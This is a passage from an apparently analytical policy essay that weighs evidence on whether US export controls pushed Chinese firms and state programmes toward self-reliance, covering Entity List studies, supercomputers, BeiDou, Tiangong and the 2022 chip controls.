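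The draft's results for companies that the United States had not listed may be more important. The draft identifies 491 such companies, all publicly traded, that imported the same kinds of American goods as the listed firms. They also raised their research spending and filed more patents, perhaps because they feared being listed next or saw a chance to take business from the listed firms. If the effect is real, a study that compares listed with unlisted firms will understate the total response, and could find no difference even when both groups are doing more research.

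### Listed firms with American research partners

*Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, finds that being placed on the Entity List reduced firms' innovation. The study matched firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent histories. The listed firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than their matches, or 14.0% fewer when patents were weighted by how often later inventors cited them.

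The whole decline came from firms that had previously co-invented with people in the United States. After they were listed, these firms worked with fewer American inventors and filed fewer patents. Firms with no such history did not file fewer patents and may have filed more. This fits the idea that foreign knowledge and a firm's own research are complements, since a firm can't easily replace an American co-inventor's know-how by hiring more engineers.

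The listing may not explain all of the lost partnerships. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that discouraged scientific work between the two countries. Cao and colleagues control for changes that affected a whole sector in a given year, but their published equation does not separately track unlisted firms that had American partners, which may also have lost partners. This omission may matter, because the study finds that unlisted Chinese firms in the same technical fields also patented less if they had worked with Americans.

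Firms with a strong research base coped better. Patenting fell less among companies with the largest stocks of earlier patents, and in industries where China was closer to the American level. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that after the 2007 rule, patenting rose most among firms that had patented before. In East Germany, too, the industries nearest the West German level gained the most from stolen information.

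### What happened to suppliers and customers

Several studies find that Chinese suppliers to the restricted sectors gain from controls, even when the target suffers. Cao and colleagues used patent citations to trace which fields build on which. Patenting rose in fields that the sanctioned fields build on, and fell in fields that build on the sanctioned ones. If the United States restricts a chipmaker, for example, Chinese firms that develop chip materials may find new customers, while firms that design devices around those chips lose a source of technology.

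Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, studied the same question with patents from both countries. In a later summary (2026), they report that upstream firms became more productive and produced more original inventions, while the sanctioned firms and those downstream did worse.

Investors seem to have expected this. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that shares in a listed firm's Chinese suppliers gained about 3.5% relative to the market between five trading days before the news of the listing and five days after, while shares in its American suppliers lost about 2.7%. Their draft is inconsistent about whether the Chinese suppliers then innovated more. The abstract reports more patents among them, but the detailed results show fewer patents among direct suppliers and more among other firms in the same industries.

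For the United States, growth among Chinese suppliers is probably more worrying than extra research by listed firms. That research may help only the firm that does it, but a new supplier can sell to every firm that American controls might later target. However, patent counts can't show whether the new suppliers' goods are as good as American ones.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every choice a researcher could make:

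| Study | Measure and data | Comparison firms | Effect on the affected firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule, 2000–2013 | Importers of dropped products | Research spending up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, 2015–2022 | Matched publicly traded firms | No significant change in research spending |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, firms added 2013–2019 | Firms with similar patent histories | Patents down 9.9% |
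| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List, 2017–2022 | Other publicly traded firms | Patents and research input up |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List, firms added up to 2023 | Other publicly traded firms | Patents and research spending up |

The scope of the control probably explains part of the difference between the first study and the next two. A firm that lost one restricted component in 2007 could still use American software, instruments and other parts to develop a replacement. A firm on the Entity List loses access to many of those as well, which makes innovation harder even though the firm has a stronger reason to attempt it.

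The effect also depends on how easily a firm can replace the goods. A firm that can buy the same component from Germany or Japan has little reason to invent one. If no one else makes the component and it is too difficult to develop, the firm may give up and spend its money elsewhere. Controls should therefore stimulate the most research on goods that are hard to buy elsewhere but that the firm's engineers could develop. The 2007 rule may have targeted many such goods, because officials had considered foreign availability when they dropped the 18 products, and the affected firms did not find other foreign sellers. Firms on the Entity List have had more ways around the restrictions. Albertson and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese firms under US restrictions formed new relationships with Chinese and other non-American suppliers.

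Selection also affects the results. The United States lists firms because they are good at something it considers dangerous, and such firms were probably going to increase their research anyway. A study that compares them with ordinary companies may therefore find an increase that listing did not cause. Hayakawa and Yang reduced this problem by matching firms on characteristics that appear in company accounts, though matching can't account for an internal plan that American intelligence knew about and the researchers did not. They found no significant increase even before matching, so selection alone can't explain why their results differ from the earlier ones.

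Patents and research spending also respond differently. A company can change its research budget within a year, while a patent may take several years of work. A firm can also file more patents without doing more research, such as by patenting small improvements it would once have ignored. A listed firm that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to pay for patents abroad, so its international filings may fall even if its engineers invent as much as before.

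On balance, this evidence suggests that the 2007 rule led Chinese firms to do more research, though the increase was probably smaller than the 49.1% estimate. The evidence that the Entity List made its targets do more research is weaker. The studies that find an increase are the most exposed to the selection problem, and the two that matched firms carefully found no rise in spending and a fall in patents. But both would miss extra research by firms that expected to be listed next.

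Firms elsewhere have responded to losing a supplier much as Chinese firms did to the 2007 rule. Liu and colleagues note that when China cut its exports of rare earths in 2010, foreign industries that depended on them developed new technology and other sources of supply. They also cite the blockade of France during the Napoleonic Wars, which kept out British yarn and encouraged French manufacturers to adopt mechanised cotton spinning. In both cases, the firms that lost their supplier were able to develop or adopt the technology they needed.

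### Why more patents need not mean a smaller gap

A patented invention may be only a minor advance. Liu and colleagues counted both invention patents and utility models, a lesser kind of patent for practical improvements. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents and found a larger fall when they weighted them by citations. If firms had responded to listing by filing many trivial patents, a plain count would have understated the damage.

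Han, Jiang and Mei found that as US and Chinese technology separated, Chinese firms patented more in the short term but had lower productivity and stock market value after two to three years. The researchers call this "reinventing the wheel". Firms spent money developing what they could once have bought, and the results were new to them but no better than the foreign products. These findings are reported in *How Does “Decoupling” Affect Firm Performance and Innovation in China*, a summary of an earlier version of the study published by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

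A domestic component that costs twice as much as the American one and performs slightly worse is a commercial failure, but it is still useful to a government that fears another embargo, because no foreign government can cut off the supply. In productivity figures, the whole extra cost counts as waste. How much the rival's response offsets the controls depends on how quickly it regains the lost capability, and the rival may regain it long before doing so is profitable.

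The technology gap also depends on how fast the leader advances. East German electronics improved but still fell further behind West Germany's. None of these firm-level studies measures how far the affected Chinese technologies lagged behind American ones before and after the controls, so they can't show how much of the controls' effect the firms offset. They do show how hard firms tried to catch up and, less clearly, what it cost them.

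Patents are another way to measure how much technology moves between the two countries. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12 to 40% in restricted fields relative to other fields. Chinese engineers probably lost little knowledge, because they could still read about the same inventions in American patents. Companies file in China mainly to protect their sales there, so the fall suggests that American firms expected to sell less.

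### Evidence on the October 2022 controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. Most of the studies above use data that end too early to show how firms adapted to these controls. Albertson and colleagues have data up to 2024, but they study the Entity List and look at firms' finances rather than their research.

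Trade data offer some early evidence on how replaceable the restricted equipment was. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, from the South Korean research institute KIEP, reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 32.5%. South Korea's exports to China dropped substantially, while those of the Netherlands rose. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) finds that when the United States imposed controls alone, American chip exports fell, while the European Union, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment. Some of the Chinese demand therefore went to other foreign suppliers rather than to Chinese ones. This weakens the controls without any spying or domestic development, and reduces the pressure on Chinese firms to build the machines themselves.

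*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) tracks activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, around four American policy dates between August 2022 and December 2024. It counts how often programmers copied a project to work on it themselves, and compares language-model projects with others. It infers programmers' regions from the time of day they were active, which is only a rough guide. These counts can show whether interest in open AI software rose after a new control, but copying a project takes one click, and most copies may lead to nothing.

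*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) examines how much Chinese inventors depend on American science. It links 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million scientific papers by shared technical phrases, then identifies which countries' papers contain those phrases. If Chinese inventors now rely more on Chinese science, as the study's title indicates, losing American research partners should do less damage today than it did to the firms Cao and colleagues studied. However, a shared phrase is weak evidence of dependence, because an inventor may have learned the idea elsewhere or worked it out independently.

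The 2022 controls will be harder to study with difference-in-differences, because they apply to the whole of China and leave no similar Chinese firms with unrestricted access to the same goods. Researchers could instead compare firms that relied heavily on advanced chips with firms that did not. But the Chinese government has also been funding its chip industry, and it often most wants to support the firms that lost the most American technology, so this comparison might not separate the effects of the controls from those of the funding.

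## Supercomputers, satellite navigation and the space station: Chinese programmes after US refusals

People often cite the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer, the BeiDou satellite navigation system and the Tiangong space station as proof that denial backfires. In each case China could not get foreign technology, or could not rely on it, and later built its own. National programmes have no matched comparison group like those in the firm studies, but their dates are usually public. Those dates can rule out some explanations, because a refusal cannot have started a programme that was already under way.

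| Chinese programme | Work began | Refusal or setback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShenWei chips and TaihuLight | 2006 or earlier | US licence rule for other Chinese centres, February 2015 | World's fastest computer, June 2016 |
| Chinese accelerator for Tianhe-2 | Before July 2015 | Same rule | Upgrade due for completion in November 2017 |
| BeiDou | 1994 | Taiwan Strait crisis, 1996; reduced role in Europe's Galileo, from about 2006 | Regional service in 2012, global in 2020 |
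| Tiangong | 1992 | Wolf Amendment, April 2011 | Station complete in late 2022 |

### The Intel chips for Tianhe-2

The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a very large set of linear equations. Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, built by China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), led the ranking from June 2013. It ran at 33.9 petaflops, or 33.9 million billion calculations a second. Most of its computing power came from Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators, chips that take over heavy calculations from the main processors. NUDT planned to replace them with Intel's next model and roughly double the machine's speed.

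On 18 February 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), which put NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the list, with case-by-case review of licence applications. The bureau believed that Tianhe-2 and its predecessor, both built with American chips, were helping Chinese work on nuclear explosives. It gave no advance warning, partly because the buyers could have used the time to stock up. In April Intel disclosed that the US government had refused it a licence to supply a Chinese supercomputer project.

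### TaihuLight was already on its way

Sixteen months after the notice, Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer with no American processors, took first place in the TOP500 ranking. TOP500's *Highlights* (2016) lists the Wuxi machine at 93 petaflops, almost three times the speed of Tianhe-2. It had 40,960 SW26010 processors, all designed in China.

TaihuLight's processor was probably in development before the embargo, although the machine's timing made it look like a response. The processor, the SW26010, was the fourth generation of the ShenWei chip line, which dates from 2006 at the latest, according to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016). The third generation had powered another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight, in 2011. According to *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer*, by team members Fu, Liao and colleagues (2016), software work on a pilot system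 began about a year before the machine's debut. That was only a few months after the notice, and a new 260-core processor takes years to design. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, also concluded that the embargo probably had no effect on TaihuLight's timetable.

The best-known example of a Chinese response to the 2015 refusal came from a group that the refusal had not targeted. The 2015 notice did not name the Wuxi centre. The United States listed the Wuxi institute behind the ShenWei chips in June 2019 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry*, 2019), and added the centre and the Shanghai organisation that designed the SW26010 in April 2021 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021).

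### A replacement accelerator, about a year late

The refusal delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade. NUDT had hoped to finish the Intel upgrade in 2016 and have the world's first machine above 100 petaflops (Feldman, 2017, *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year*). Scientific Computing World at first reported a delay only until later in 2016, but in September 2017 the work was about a quarter done, with completion due that November (HPCwire, 2017).

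NUDT used its own chip, the Matrix-2000, instead of the Intel accelerators. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, calls this "plan B". Each Matrix-2000 could reach about 2.5 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop), compared with 1.0 for the Intel chip it replaced and about 3.5 for the one NUDT had wanted. The upgraded machine had a theoretical peak of just over 100 petaflops and reached about 61 on the Linpack benchmark. It kept its Intel main processors from 2013.

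A Japanese supercomputer using the same new Intel chip was due to enter full service in December 2016, so NUDT might not have finished its Intel upgrade much before then, even without the refusal. In that case, the refusal delayed the upgrade by about a year.

Without a replacement, NUDT would have lost 60 months of faster computing over five years because of the refusal. If the delay was exactly twelve months, the Matrix-2000 restored 48 of those months, an offset of 80%. Over the first year alone, the offset was zero. The five-year offset would also be zero if NUDT would have finished its own accelerator by late 2017 even without the refusal.

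NUDT had probably begun the chip before the notice, since one of its professors, Lu Yutong, presented the Matrix-2000 at a conference in July 2015, only five months after it. The refusal seems to have turned a backup project into the main plan, and probably brought it more money and urgency.

### What TaihuLight could not do well

TaihuLight's Linpack score overstated how well it could run many scientific programs, because Linpack mostly tests arithmetic. Those programs spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory, and TaihuLight's memory was small and slow. The whole machine had 1.3 petabytes for more than 10 million cores, slightly less than Japan's K computer, which had about a tenth of its speed. *International HPC Activities*, a 2016 presentation by Dongarra, one of the compilers of the TOP500, compared TaihuLight's SW26010 chip with the new Intel accelerator. The Chinese chip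 could do 22 calculations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, while the Intel chip could do 7, so the Chinese chip was more likely to sit idle waiting for data.

A second test, HPCG, measures this weakness by using equations that require more data movement. *HPCG Update* (Dongarra, Heroux and Luszczek, 2016) reports that in June 2016 Tianhe-2 came first with 0.58 petaflops and TaihuLight came third with 0.37. On this test, the older machine with American chips was more than 50% faster than the machine with Chinese chips that had just displaced it.

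Existing software also ran badly on TaihuLight unless programmers rewrote it. Dongarra cites a climate program that grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000 and took ten people to convert. Still, a Chinese team used TaihuLight to simulate the atmosphere and won the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing.

### From "Anything but from the US" to LineShine

The 2015 refusal may have had a larger effect on later plans. Dongarra described the Chinese attitude after it as "Anything but from the US", and reported that the latest five-year plan aimed for a machine ten times faster, at one exaflop (1,000 petaflops), without American chips. In practice, China was slower to stop using American technology. Of the 109 Chinese systems on the November 2015 list, 108 used American processor technology, and Sugon, one of the three Chinese teams working towards an exaflop, used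 a design licensed from the American company AMD.

China had also wanted its own chips before 2015, as the ShenWei line shows, and its 2011 to 2015 research plan had already supported both of its 100-petaflop machines. It would almost certainly have tried to build an exaflop machine even without the embargo. The embargo gave it a stronger reason to use Chinese processors, and NUDT had to change the most because it had until then bought its main chips from Intel.

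Two Chinese exaflop machines were reportedly running by 2021, but their operators did not submit them to the TOP500. LineShine in Shenzhen became the first Chinese machine to lead the list since TaihuLight when it entered at number one in June 2026 with 2,198 petaflops, and it kept first place in November (TOP500, 2026). Its chief designer, Lu Yutong, had presented the Matrix-2000 eleven years earlier. She now directs the national supercomputing centres in Shenzhen and Guangzhou (Shenzhen Government Online, 2026), both of which are on the Entity List.

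LineShine fixed TaihuLight's main weakness by placing fast memory next to the processors, and it also leads the HPCG ranking, with 22 petaflops. Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) dates the start of hardware development to 2023, after the refusals. But LineShine's builders have not disclosed who manufactured the processors or by what process, so it is hard to tell how much foreign technology went into them. The 2015 rule withheld finished chips from four institutions but did not stop Chinese factories from buying foreign chipmaking equipment, which the United States restricted much more heavily from 2022.

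Ranking first on the TOP500 is also a limited measure of national computing power. Experts told Reuters that LineShine may show more about Beijing's wish to appear self-sufficient than about China's position in AI (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

### BeiDou and the fear of losing GPS

The United States never refused China the civilian GPS signal, which is free to anyone with a receiver. China's problem was that the US military controlled it. Until May 2000 the military deliberately made the signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. It also kept a better, encrypted signal for the United States and its allies, and could interfere with the civilian one in a war.

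In March 1996, during the Taiwan Strait crisis, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan before the island's presidential election. More than a decade later, a retired Chinese colonel told a Hong Kong newspaper that the army had lost track of two of the missiles, probably because the Americans had disrupted GPS. He called it an unforgettable humiliation and said it had persuaded the military to build its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou.

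No public evidence confirms that the United States interfered with the signal, and the dates don't support the colonel's account of how BeiDou began. The Chinese engineer Chen Fangyun proposed a two-satellite navigation system in 1983, and Chinese researchers tested the idea in 1989. The Chinese government says construction of the first BeiDou system began in 1994, two years before the crisis.

That first system was cheap but limited. A GPS receiver uses signals from at least four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. BeiDou had only two satellites, so the user's device had to send a signal back through them to a ground station, which calculated the two distances, took the user's height from a terrain map, and sent back the position. The system worked only in and around China, could serve a limited number of users at once, and required soldiers to transmit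 signals that an enemy might detect. Any military that could afford a system like GPS would have wanted to replace this one, whatever had happened in 1996.

China launched the first two satellites in late 2000. A government white paper on space published that November already set the goal of building an independent navigation system in stages. The crisis may have made the military more willing to pay for the later stages, but the next stage did not begin until 2004.

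By then China had also joined Galileo, the European Union's planned rival to GPS. It signed an agreement in October 2003 and promised about €200 million, but European governments kept it out of the encrypted service meant for police and armed forces. China lost most of its remaining role in 2007, when the EU reorganised Galileo under full public funding. It had begun the second BeiDou system in 2004, while its work with Galileo was just starting, so it had never meant to rely on Europe alone. Many accounts nonetheless date China's turn to BeiDou to 2007.

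Galileo may have helped BeiDou, as some early satellites of the second BeiDou system reportedly carried atomic clocks from a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo. China also moved faster than the Europeans, launching a satellite in April 2007 that used frequencies overlapping with those planned for Galileo's encrypted service. Under international rules, the first user of a frequency has a strong claim to it.

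If exclusion from Galileo led China to expand BeiDou, the most plausible result is the global system. China began it in 2009, soon after losing its place in Galileo, and completed it in 2020 with 30 satellites. BeiDou's regional service had started in 2012, and China might have been content with that for longer if it had had full access to Galileo's encrypted signals.

Even so, other countries' choices suggest that China would have built a global system eventually. The Soviet Union started its own, GLONASS, in the 1970s. The Europeans were American allies who had never lost access to GPS, but they spent billions building Galileo because they did not want to depend on a foreign military. Since access to GPS did not stop them, it probably would not have stopped China either.

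### The Wolf Amendment and Tiangong

In April 2011 Congress barred NASA, the American space agency, from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies without specific permission. It also barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors. The provision is named after Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget. Congress has renewed it every year, and later versions let NASA proceed with a project after certifying to Congress that the project poses no security risk.

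China completed a three-module space station, Tiangong, eleven years after the amendment, but had planned to build one long before it. On 21 September 1992 China's leaders approved a human spaceflight programme in three steps: first a crewed spacecraft, then a small laboratory, then a large station. The first Chinese astronaut flew in 2003. In September 2010, seven months before the amendment, the leadership approved the detailed plan for the station, with completion due around 2020. China launched a small test laboratory, Tiangong-1, only five months after the amendment, but it had obviously taken longer than that to build.

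The amendment did not speed up the work either. China launched the core module in April 2021 and finished the station in late 2022, about two years behind the original target. The main cause of the delay was the 2017 failure of the Long March 5, the heavy rocket that shared its design with the station's launcher.

The amendment ended little actual cooperation. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed in 2009 to discuss working together on human spaceflight, and NASA's head had visited China in October 2010, but neither step led to a joint project. Because China lost so little, it is almost meaningless to ask how far it offset the loss. In the 1990s, Russia had sold China much of the foreign help it wanted, including spacecraft technology and training for two astronauts.

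China has never been a partner in the International Space Station, and this older exclusion might have mattered more. A Chinese official said publicly in 2007 that China would like to join. Europe, Japan and Canada joined, and none built its own station. If China had been invited early, it might have contributed a module instead of building Tiangong, or at least built Tiangong later. But the American-led partnership took its present form only after Russia joined in 1993, and by then China had already approved a station as the goal of its programme.

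## The chip export controls since October 2022

The 2015 US rule kept advanced chips from four Chinese institutions. On 7 October 2022 the US government applied similar limits to all of China and also restricted the machines and expert help that Chinese companies would need to make such chips themselves. Since then Chinese toolmakers have taken a much larger share of their home market, and the best Chinese AI models have stayed within a few months of the best American ones. Critics cite both facts as evidence that the controls backfired.

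### What the rules restrict

The first part of the package covers the most powerful AI chips, computers that contain them, and anything meant for a Chinese supercomputer. It also applies to many chips made outside the United States, because the US government claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory, including TSMC's in Taiwan, uses American machines or software.

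The second part covers chipmaking. Chip generations carry labels in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer generation that fits more transistors into the same area. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters need a licence to supply a factory in China that makes any of these:

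- logic chips, which do calculations, with modern three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below
- DRAM chips, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm or below
- NAND flash chips, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

Officials normally refuse an export licence if a Chinese company owns the factory, and decide case by case when a multinational owns it. Chinese factories that make older chips can still buy most foreign equipment.

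The third part of the controls requires Americans to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese factory develop or make chips. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written in late 2024, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says this mattered because foreign toolmakers had helped Chinese customers plan factories, install machines and fix production problems. Some had also done research for them under contract. Chinese toolmakers had also been able to hire American experts and buy American components, and the new rules restricted both.

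The United States had already restricted Chinese chipmaking before October 2022. In 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for ASML to sell its most advanced machine to SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips. It added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020. So the baseline for judging the effects of the 2022 rules is a China that was already short of some equipment and expected to lose more.

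### How the rules changed from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the US government restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirement to 21 other countries that are under an American arms embargo, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. Japan and the Netherlands had meanwhile agreed to tighten their own rules, though not to match the American ones exactly. The US added more restrictions in December 2024.

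The Biden administration made its last major change to the controls in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country and put export controls on some model weights. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 the United States reopened some direct chip sales to China. The default had been to refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, but officials began to consider applications case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must check who will use the chips, including remote users, and have an independent American laboratory test them. They must also certify that American customers have enough supply.

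### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, for example by renting computing in a Malaysian data centre and sending its data and programs there over the internet. The 2022 rules dealt mainly with shipments of goods, so remote use was a large gap.

The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule may have opened another way around the controls. Quartz (2026) reported suspicions that Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that companies headquartered in China needed a licence wherever they operated, and that this requirement was older than the abandoned rule. A spokesperson said it dated from 2023.

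The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting directly. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

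990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is a small cluster, since companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. The rule counts data centres that work together as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading Chinese customers over several sites. Operators whose data centres already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

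The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the planned controls on model weights, so the labs' own security is again the main protection for the weights of American models.

### Smuggling and front companies

Chips are small and made by the million, so they are easy to hide. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a CSIS paper by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, contrasts them with chipmaking machines, which are heavy, few in number and need specialists to install and maintain them. The Soviet Union smuggled in thousands of pieces of chipmaking equipment, but today's most advanced machines depend far more on the manufacturer's support.

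In one case, Singapore charged three men with fraud over $390 million worth of Dell and Supermicro servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. The men allegedly bought the servers through a company called "Luxuriate Your Life" before sending them to Malaysia. Vendors in Shenzhen told the *New York Times* about sales involving hundreds or thousands of restricted chips. Nobody has a reliable total, and the known cases came to light largely by chance.

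Huawei reportedly used shell companies to order about 2 million chiplets from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Chiplets are the pieces of silicon that do a processor's calculations. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor combines two of them, so the order was enough for up to a million processors. TSMC stopped production when it discovered the deception.

This case makes it harder to estimate how well China has replaced foreign chips. An Ascend processor counts as Chinese in sales figures because Huawei designed and sold it, even if a Taiwanese factory made the silicon. So some of the apparent growth in China's AI chip industry may have come from evading the controls, which Huawei can't repeat in this way now that TSMC is watching for it.

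### Chinese state funding and stockpiles

In 2014 and 2015, the Chinese government launched its largest effort to build a chip industry. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by CSIS, puts public funding since then at about $150 billion, compared with the roughly $53 billion authorised by the American CHIPS Act of 2022. China aimed to make 70% of the chips it used by the end of 2025 but reached about 30%.

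Only funding that the controls prompted counts toward the offset, but the $150 billion total includes eight years of spending from before October 2022. Some toolmakers were already receiving very large grants by then. Naura, one of the biggest, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone.

Chinese chipmakers also bought as much foreign equipment as they could while it was still legal. Allen found that sales by the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML and the two leading Japanese firms also did better in China than elsewhere. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that they expected Chinese purchases to fall because customers were still struggling to absorb what they had bought.

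Stockpiling lets a country postpone the effect of a control without stealing or inventing anything. It works best when the seller announces restrictions in stages, as the United States has done since 2022. The benefit is temporary, though, because chipmaking machines wear out and need spare parts. Older machines also can't do the work of the newer ones that China was never able to buy.

### The domestic share of chipmaking equipment

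Shivakumar and colleagues report that Chinese machines made up about 10 to 15% of China's chipmaking equipment market before the controls, and that the share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. In etching and thin-film deposition, the steps that remove and add layers of material on a chip, Chinese firms now supply 40%. These are the strongest figures for the view that the controls accelerated China's progress.

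For 2023, the first full year of the controls, Allen gives a figure of 9.6% and also cites an estimate of 15% from the research firm Bernstein. Neither is above the range for the years before the controls. A rise from at most 15% in 2023 to 25% in 2024 would be very fast, so the estimates may not count the same things.

Stockpiling also distorts the domestic share of equipment spending. Suppose Chinese factories spend $40 billion on equipment in one year, $10 billion of it on Chinese machines. The next year, having stocked up, they cut foreign purchases from $30 billion to $20 billion and still spend $10 billion on Chinese machines. The domestic share rises from 25% to 33%, although Chinese toolmakers' sales haven't grown. This could explain part of the 2025 increase, since foreign toolmakers had predicted such a fall in purchases.

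Most of the gains were probably in equipment for older chips. Naura, for instance, reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm production lines. Shivakumar and colleagues note that the 35% share exceeds a 30% target in Made in China 2025, the government's industrial plan. But Allen quotes the plan's technical roadmap as setting the 30% target for equipment at 20 to 14 nm, a harder category, so a figure for the whole market can't show whether China met it.

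So Chinese toolmakers gained most in the areas that the United States had restricted least. Those gains may still help them make more advanced machines later, because a company that sells thousands of machines for older chips earns money for research and learns from its customers' problems.

### Chinese chips and the attempt at EUV lithography

Public figures for the number of AI chips that Huawei and SMIC make are scarce, but more is known about the quality of Chinese chips. SMIC has made advanced processors for Huawei's phones and computers, which many people thought impossible after the United States cut Huawei off in 2019. Huawei's Pura 70 phone, released in 2024, had 33 components from Chinese suppliers and 5 from elsewhere. In the near term, however, the controls have kept Chinese factories from going much beyond the 7 nm generation. In January 2026, Zhejiang province set a target of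 designing and making 7 to 3 nm chips within five years. TSMC had been mass-producing 3 nm chips since 2022.

Chinese companies are selling AI chips in large numbers. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, and at least nine Chinese firms have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 chips. The market research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. However, Alibaba's chip is reportedly comparable to Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with earlier American limits. Nvidia's H200 performs more than six times as many operations a second as the H20.

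The main obstacle to better chips is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on silicon. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet light and must print the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and causes defects. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use much shorter wavelengths and can print the same layers in fewer passes. Only ASML sells them, and China has never been able to buy one.

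Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. If the reports are right, this is a real achievement, but a working laboratory machine is still far from one that can print chips reliably all day. The project also can't be attributed entirely to the 2022 rules, because China had already set a goal in 2015 of making EUV machines before 2030, and it lost access to ASML's EUV machines in 2019.

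The EUV project combines domestic research with knowledge taken from abroad. Allen cites a report in the Dutch newspaper *NRC* that an ASML employee who had stolen trade secrets later went to work for Huawei. As in the Soviet bomb project, people who knew how the foreign version worked could steer domestic engineers away from wrong approaches.

### The argument that controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers

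For decades the Chinese government gave its chip companies money but couldn't make other Chinese companies want their products. Factory managers knew that foreign machines worked, and trying a new Chinese one risked ruining expensive silicon. Without customers, Chinese toolmakers couldn't find and fix the faults that only show up in a busy factory, so their machines stayed worse and managers had even less reason to buy them.

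According to Shivakumar and colleagues, the controls broke this cycle. Because a factory could now lose its foreign supplier at any moment, buying from Chinese suppliers became the safer choice, even for equipment that was still legal to import. The controls brought customers and domestic suppliers together in a way that subsidies had not. This explains why the domestic share could stay low through years of heavy spending and then rise quickly. It also fits the firm-level studies, in which Chinese suppliers gained when the United States restricted their customers.

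Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of storage chips, acted on this fear as early as 2019, before any major American control applied to it. It began removing American technology from its supply chain, a project that involved more than 800 full-time staff at the company and its suppliers. In 2018 the United States had cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from American chips, and Chinese leaders treated that as a turning point. By October 2022 Yangtze Memory had been preparing for about three years, so much of the fear cannot be counted as an effect of the 2022 rules, though it can be counted as an effect of American chip restrictions as a whole.

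### Allen's argument that the controls slowed an existing plan

Allen argues that China had already decided to replace foreign chipmaking equipment. The technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, published in September 2015, set these goals:

| Goal | Deadline |
|---|---|
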